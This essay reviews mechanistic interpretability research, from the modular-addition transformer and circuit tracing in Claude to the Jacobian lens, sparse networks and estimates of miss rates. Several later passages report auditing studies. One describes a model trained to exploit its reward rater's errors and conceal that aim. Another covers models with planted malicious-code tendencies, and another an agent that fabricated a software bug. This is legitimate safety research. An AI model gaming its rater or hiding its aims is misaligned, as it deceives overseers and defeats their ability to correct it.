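A programmer can define a network that learns to recognise objects in fewer than 100 lines of code, but the trained network has millions of weights. Lillicrap and Kording argue that such a network is far easier to understand through its objective, its learning rule and the arrangement of its units than through its weights. They suspect that the same is true of brains, and that neuroscientists should pay more attention to learning and development.

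This kind of understanding can be useful before anyone examines the network's internals. Someone who knows that the training rewards only correct labels, and that every wolf in the training photographs stands in snow, can predict that the network may learn to detect snow. But this prediction requires knowing the photographs as well as the code, and a language model's training data can be as hard to survey as its weights. The recipe also explains why a network acquired an ability better than it explains how the network uses that ability, as with AlphaZero's short training program.

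Lillicrap and Kording also compare tic-tac-toe with Go. A few rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe well: complete a line if you can, block your opponent if you must, and otherwise prefer the centre and the corners. Nobody has a comparable list for playing Go as well as the best programs. So whether a network's skill can be described briefly seems to depend more on the task than on the number of weights. Lillicrap and Kording think a brief description is unlikely for complicated tasks, but acknowledge that nobody has proved it impossible.

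Newer work hasn't supplied such a proof. Nguyen says networks carry out computations for which "no succinct or human-comprehensible description may exist", and he asks what science should do if that is so. He presents this as a possibility and gives reasons to take it seriously, such as the many rival explanations that can fit the same behaviour. He also grants that code and mathematics specify a network completely and that researchers can already predict some results of training. He cites the more optimistic paper by Jamie Simon and his colleagues.

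In *Automation Without Understanding*, Park (2026) thinks that existing tools reveal only fragments of large models. But he describes a small network that had learned modular arithmetic, in which 9 o'clock plus 5 hours is 2 o'clock. Researchers worked out that it added numbers using rotations around a circle, and Park says they could work this out only because they recognised the mathematics of Fourier analysis. People without that training could have studied the same weights for years and wrongly concluded that there was nothing to find.

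## What has been explained inside trained neural networks, and how is it checked?

The network that learned modular arithmetic is still the clearest case of a trained network that has been explained almost completely. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a very small *transformer*, the type of network behind today's language models, to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113, so that 100 + 20 is 7. The network had four attention heads and 512 ordinary units. They gave it the answers for 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs, and after long training it also got nearly all the others right.

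### Addition by rotation

Imagine a clock face with 113 numbers on it. If you turn the hand by a steps and then by b steps, it points to a + b, and passing the top takes off 113 automatically. The network does something similar at several speeds. At speed k, each step turns the hand through an angle w = 2πk/113. The first weights convert a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and do the same for b. The middle of the network then combines them with a formula from school trigonometry, and a similar one for the sine:

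cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

Finally, each possible answer c gets a score proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the right answer.

One speed isn't enough. At speed 14, eight steps take the hand through 112/113 of a full turn, so an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 where the right answer scores 1. The network therefore adds up the scores for five speeds, which are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5, and the answer that is wrong by 8 would score only

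0.998 − 0.990 + 0.819 + 0.986 − 0.418 ≈ 1.4

Many wrong explanations could fit a network that adds correctly, so Nanda and colleagues tested this one by interfering with the parts it mentions. They replaced the activity of 433 of the 512 units with values calculated from simple trigonometric formulas. The network got just as many answers right, and its error (a measure of how much probability it gives to wrong answers) rose by only 3 per cent. The error grew much larger when they removed any one of the five speeds from the output, and fell by 70 per cent when they removed everything else. When they deleted the sine and cosine patterns for all five speeds from the units' activity, the network did worse than guessing.

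The explanation also showed why the network, which had first memorized its examples, suddenly began to get new sums right after about 10,000 passes through them. Because the researchers knew the mechanism, they could measure how well it worked on its own at every stage of training. It had been forming since about pass 1,400, and the sudden improvement came when training removed the memorized answers. The researchers couldn't have predicted when that would happen, though, and their single-speed formulas fit the other 79 units less well.

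### Clocks and pizzas

*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), a follow-up on related tasks, called this algorithm "completely understandable". But *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) showed that very similar networks often add in another way. Its name for the method above is the Clock. In the alternative, the Pizza, the network averages the positions of a and b on the circle instead of multiplying their sines and cosines. The average is the point halfway along the straight line between them:

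average = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (the point on the circle at angle w(a + b)/2)

The direction of this point determines the sum. But if a and b are on opposite sides of the circle, the halfway point is the centre, which has no direction. Researchers can therefore tell the two methods apart, because only a Pizza network should give weak scores for such pairs at that speed. Changing a network's width or the strength of its attention can switch it abruptly from one method to the other, and some networks contain several imperfect Pizzas side by side.

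*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that Clocks and Pizzas do the same thing at a coarser level of description. It compares both to the Chinese remainder theorem. By that theorem, 11 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. This works because 15 is 3 times 5. 113 is prime, so it can't be split exactly like this, but an approximate version works. Speed 14 narrows the answer to numbers about eight apart, the other speeds favour numbers with other spacings, and only the right answer fits all of them.

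The account of the original network passed its tests and still holds. But it would have been a mistake to assume that closely related networks work the same way, because whether they do depends on the level of detail considered.

### Tracing one answer through Claude

Language models are millions of times larger, and researchers have mostly explained single answers. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, with a method that *Circuit Tracing* describes in full. They trained a *replacement model*, in which 30 million features replace Claude's ordinary units. For a given prompt, they then calculated how strongly each active feature influences the others and the answer, and kept only the strongest influences. The result is a diagram of the steps from prompt to answer.

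In one example, Claude had to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In the diagram, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to favour the answer, Austin. The diagram also shows a more direct path from the Dallas features to the answer.

That diagram describes the replacement, so Lindsey and colleagues checked it by intervening in Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, Claude named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, it gave an answer that wasn't a capital. When they replaced the Texas features with California features found using a question about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that Claude used the intermediate step, because we wouldn't expect a model that had only memorized "Dallas, so Austin" to name California's capital.

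The researchers also found that when Claude adds numbers, one path works out the last digit while another estimates the size of the answer. When Claude writes rhyming poems, features for the last word of a line are often active before it starts the line, although the researchers found this in only about half the poems they examined.

Lindsey and colleagues say that their diagrams give them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that even these diagrams show only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The replacement model doesn't reproduce Claude exactly, so every diagram includes error terms that nobody can interpret. It also copies Claude's attention patterns, so the diagrams don't show why Claude attends to one word rather than another.

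### Words that a model has not written

A newer method is cheaper and covers a different part of the computation. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so. A language model writes one *token*, a word or part of a word, at a time. For each layer, the researchers calculated how a tiny change in activity there would change the activity of the last layer, at that point in the text and later, and averaged the result over 1,000 texts:

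J = average of (change in the last layer ÷ tiny change in this layer)

From J they could work out which tokens any pattern of activity makes the model more likely to write. The averaging removes effects specific to a single text. The method, called the *Jacobian lens*, gives a ranked list of words for every layer and every position in the text.

For example, they asked Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has. "Spider" came high on the list in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. When they replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. When they asked for (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the list in that order.

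| What the researchers swapped | How often it worked |
|---|---|
| the unspoken middle step in 50 questions like the one about the spider | 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 70% for Sonnet 4.5 and for Opus 4.5 |
| one concept for another, such as France for China, in 16 kinds of question | 76 of 192 trials, or 101 with a swap of double strength |
| only the part of a concept's pattern that the lens can express, when the model had to name something it was thinking of | 59% |
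| only the rest of the pattern, about 93% of it | 5% |

The lens leaves most of the model's activity unexplained. The patterns it can express never account for more than a tenth of the variation in a layer's activity. When the model read a Spanish passage and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French", it named Victor Hugo as a famous author in the passage's language, yet it continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares such routine processing to the way our brains control posture and breathing without our noticing. (The word "workspace" comes from a theory of consciousness, but Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model experiences anything.)

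They also made a riskier prediction, that if a model reasons with the same patterns it would use to speak, training it on what to say when interrupted should also change how it behaves without interruption. They trained Haiku 4.5 to reflect honestly when stopped during a task and asked to reflect. Then, without asking for any reflection, they had it report on work in which an agent had fabricated a software bug. Its average dishonesty score had fallen from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they removed the patterns for 176 words related to ethics and reflection, the score rose back to 0.22. In a second test, the score fell from 0.38 to 0.05, but removing such patterns raised it only to 0.23, so the training must also have worked in ways their explanation doesn't cover.

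Anthropic invited outside experts to respond in the *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache write that swapping the contents of a mind in this way "remains a dream for neuroscientists". Neel Nanda, who led the work on modular addition and now heads a team at Google DeepMind, reports that he has replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model from another company. He is convinced that models store intermediate results in this way, but less sure of the details. He also points out that the lens finds variables but not algorithms, so it shows that the model got from 21 to 42 but not how it doubled the number.

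### Networks trained to be readable

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI changed the network instead of the method for studying it. They trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest networks, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

They then chose 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether to close quoted text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it with every other part of the network held at its average activity. The circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary networks that predicted code equally well. The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One unit detects an opening quotation mark, another registers whether it is single or double, and an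 attention head finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the text.

Gao and colleagues' best test was of a circuit that counts brackets. In Python, a list inside another list has to end with two closing brackets, so the network has to track how deeply a list is nested. The circuit marks every opening bracket and averages the marks over all the text so far. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give 0.2, but two in 100 tokens give 0.02, less than the 0.1 from a single bracket in 10. The researchers therefore predicted that the network would close a very long nested list with only one bracket, and that stray brackets in an earlier comment would make it close a simple list with two. Both predictions were correct. The long lists also caused the same error in ordinary networks of similar ability, which suggests that those networks count in a similar way.

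This account comes very close to the doctor's standard for the mole network because it is short, people can reason with it, and it predicts mistakes nobody had looked for. But the researchers explained only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple. In circuits for harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several units that also did other jobs. Sparse networks also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones of the same ability, so Gao and colleagues don't expect anyone to build a leading model this way.

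Later work has examined single weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that researchers could interpret a substantial fraction of the remaining weights in sparse networks, but far fewer in ordinary ones.

### Several explanations for one network

Several different explanations of the same network can pass tests like these. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes experiments on small networks in which researchers found many different circuits that each reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly. For any one circuit, they also found several algorithms it could be carrying out. All of these explanations met the field's strict causal standards.

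A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose a unit is on only when both of its inputs are on. If "on" means yes, the unit computes "and". If "off" means yes, its output is yes whenever at least one input is yes, so it computes "or". No experiment on the unit can show which reading is right, because both predict the same results. This conflict is harmless because anyone can translate one reading into the other. Other conflicts are less harmless, such as when two accounts place the same step in different parts of the network.

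How much it matters that a network can have several good explanations depends on the standard of understanding. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, require a mechanistic explanation to be causal and falsifiable. If two explanations predict different results for some intervention, researchers can carry it out and reject at least one of them. If they predict the same results for every intervention, either is enough to predict and control the network, but not to identify the one true mechanism. Having several good explanations is also poor evidence that a network can't be explained.

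Two explanations of a network may fit every test so far but predict different outputs for an input that nobody has tried. Researchers can test every possible input to a network that adds numbers below 113, but they can't do that with a language model.

### Tests with a known answer

Interventions can show that a mechanism matters, but measuring how often an interpretability method misses mechanisms requires test cases where the mechanisms are already known. Few good tests of this kind exist for language models.

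Some researchers test their methods on a mechanism that others have already described. GPT-2 Small, an early language model, can complete "the war lasted from 1732 to 17" with a later year, and in 2023 a team worked out by hand which parts of the model do this. Arthur Conmy and colleagues then tried an automatic method, which selected 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 connections, all of them in the circuit found by hand. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* uses the same task to test circuit tracing. But the "known" answer is itself an interpretation, so such tests mainly show whether two methods agree, and both could miss the same thing.

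A better check is to plant a known answer in a model and see whether investigators can find it. In the 2025 experiment that Amodei cites, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit the errors of the automatic system that rated its answers, and to hide this aim. Four teams investigated the model without being told the aim. Three found it, and the fourth was the only one without access to the model's weights or training data. Later that year Anthropic gave AI agents the same task. A single agent found the aim in 13 per cent of attempts, and combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42 per cent.

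Gurnee and colleagues also tried the Jacobian lens on models with planted faults. It listed "reward" and "bias" in a model with an aim of this kind, and "secretly" and "trick" in one that tended to write malicious code. The results are encouraging, but the researchers already knew what was wrong with the models, which makes the right words much easier to notice.

### Full explanation or useful tools?

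Interpretability researchers disagree about what to aim for. Gao and colleagues say their ultimate goal is to understand everything a model computes. Nanda and his team announced in December 2025 that they had largely given up that goal to work on problems where they can measure whether interpretability helps. They were disappointed with the progress towards full explanation and had seen simpler methods do as well on practical tasks.

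Leo Gao replied within days. He argued that a real understanding of networks would be useful for many purposes, including solving problems nobody can foresee, and that researchers are making measurable progress as their circuits become smaller and more faithful.

Nanda, on the pragmatic side, wrote in July 2026 that he wants to use the Jacobian lens to check Google's Gemini models. He expects it to be moderately useful, mostly for suggesting hypotheses that investigators then test by other means. He also expects it to miss important things and raise many false alarms, and says that basically no existing technique can reliably flag everything. Lindsey and colleagues are just as cautious about circuit tracing, saying that if it found nothing wrong with a model, that would be only modest evidence that the model is safe.

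Nanda seems right about large models for now, since a method that gives insight into a quarter of prompts can help researchers decide where to look but can't rule much out. Gao's argument is strongest for rare failures. A tool that researchers tune on known faults may not catch an unfamiliar one, while the account of the bracket circuit predicted failures that nobody had seen. But he hasn't shown that such accounts are possible for large models, and he and his colleagues admit that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the opposite assumption the *Principle of Explanatory Optimism* and describe it as a conjecture that mechanistic interpretability needs in order to succeed.

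### How often do the methods miss, and how often do they invent?

Researchers now know, for example, how a small network adds numbers, how a sparse one closes a quotation, and which unstated concept a large model used to answer some two-step questions. They don't know how a large model works out most of those concepts, or how it writes fluent Spanish.

The results give a rough idea of the miss rate for large models:

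| Test | Successes | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| teams with full access looking for a planted aim | 3 of 3 | anything up to 0.63 |
| one AI agent looking for the same aim | 13% | 0.87 |
| many AI agents together | 42% | 0.58 |
| swaps of an unspoken middle step | 54–70% | at most 0.30–0.46 |
| circuit tracing on ordinary prompts | about 25% | at most 0.75 |

The last two rows are marked "at most" because some of the failures may be prompts for which the model didn't use a step of that kind, so there was nothing to find. These figures assume the successes were genuine. The planted aim was also only one aim in one model, and everyone knew there was something to look for. For a typical question about a large model, a miss rate of at least 0.6 seems a reasonable guess.

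Much less is known about the false-find rate. All four teams examined a model that had a hidden aim, so nobody learned how often they would have reported one in a model without it. When people only look for a pattern in the texts that activate part of a network, the rate can be very high, as it was for BERT. It is much lower for interventions. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped only the part of a concept's pattern that the lens can't express, just 5 per cent of trials gave the answer expected from swapping the concept itself. That isn't a true measurement of the false-find rate, because this part may carry some information about the concept. A guess of 0.1 for explanations that have passed such a test allows for this and for researchers who pick their best examples. It would be far too low if an explanation had to identify the one true mechanism, since rival accounts can pass the same tests.

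If a search misses 60% of the explanations that exist and reports one in 10% of the cases where none exists, and the starting probability that no explanation exists is 20%, then a failed search raises that probability only to 27%, while a successful one lowers it to 6%. The two error rates are partly guesswork. Researchers could measure them by planting a hidden aim in ten of twenty models and giving all twenty to investigators without saying which ten have it.
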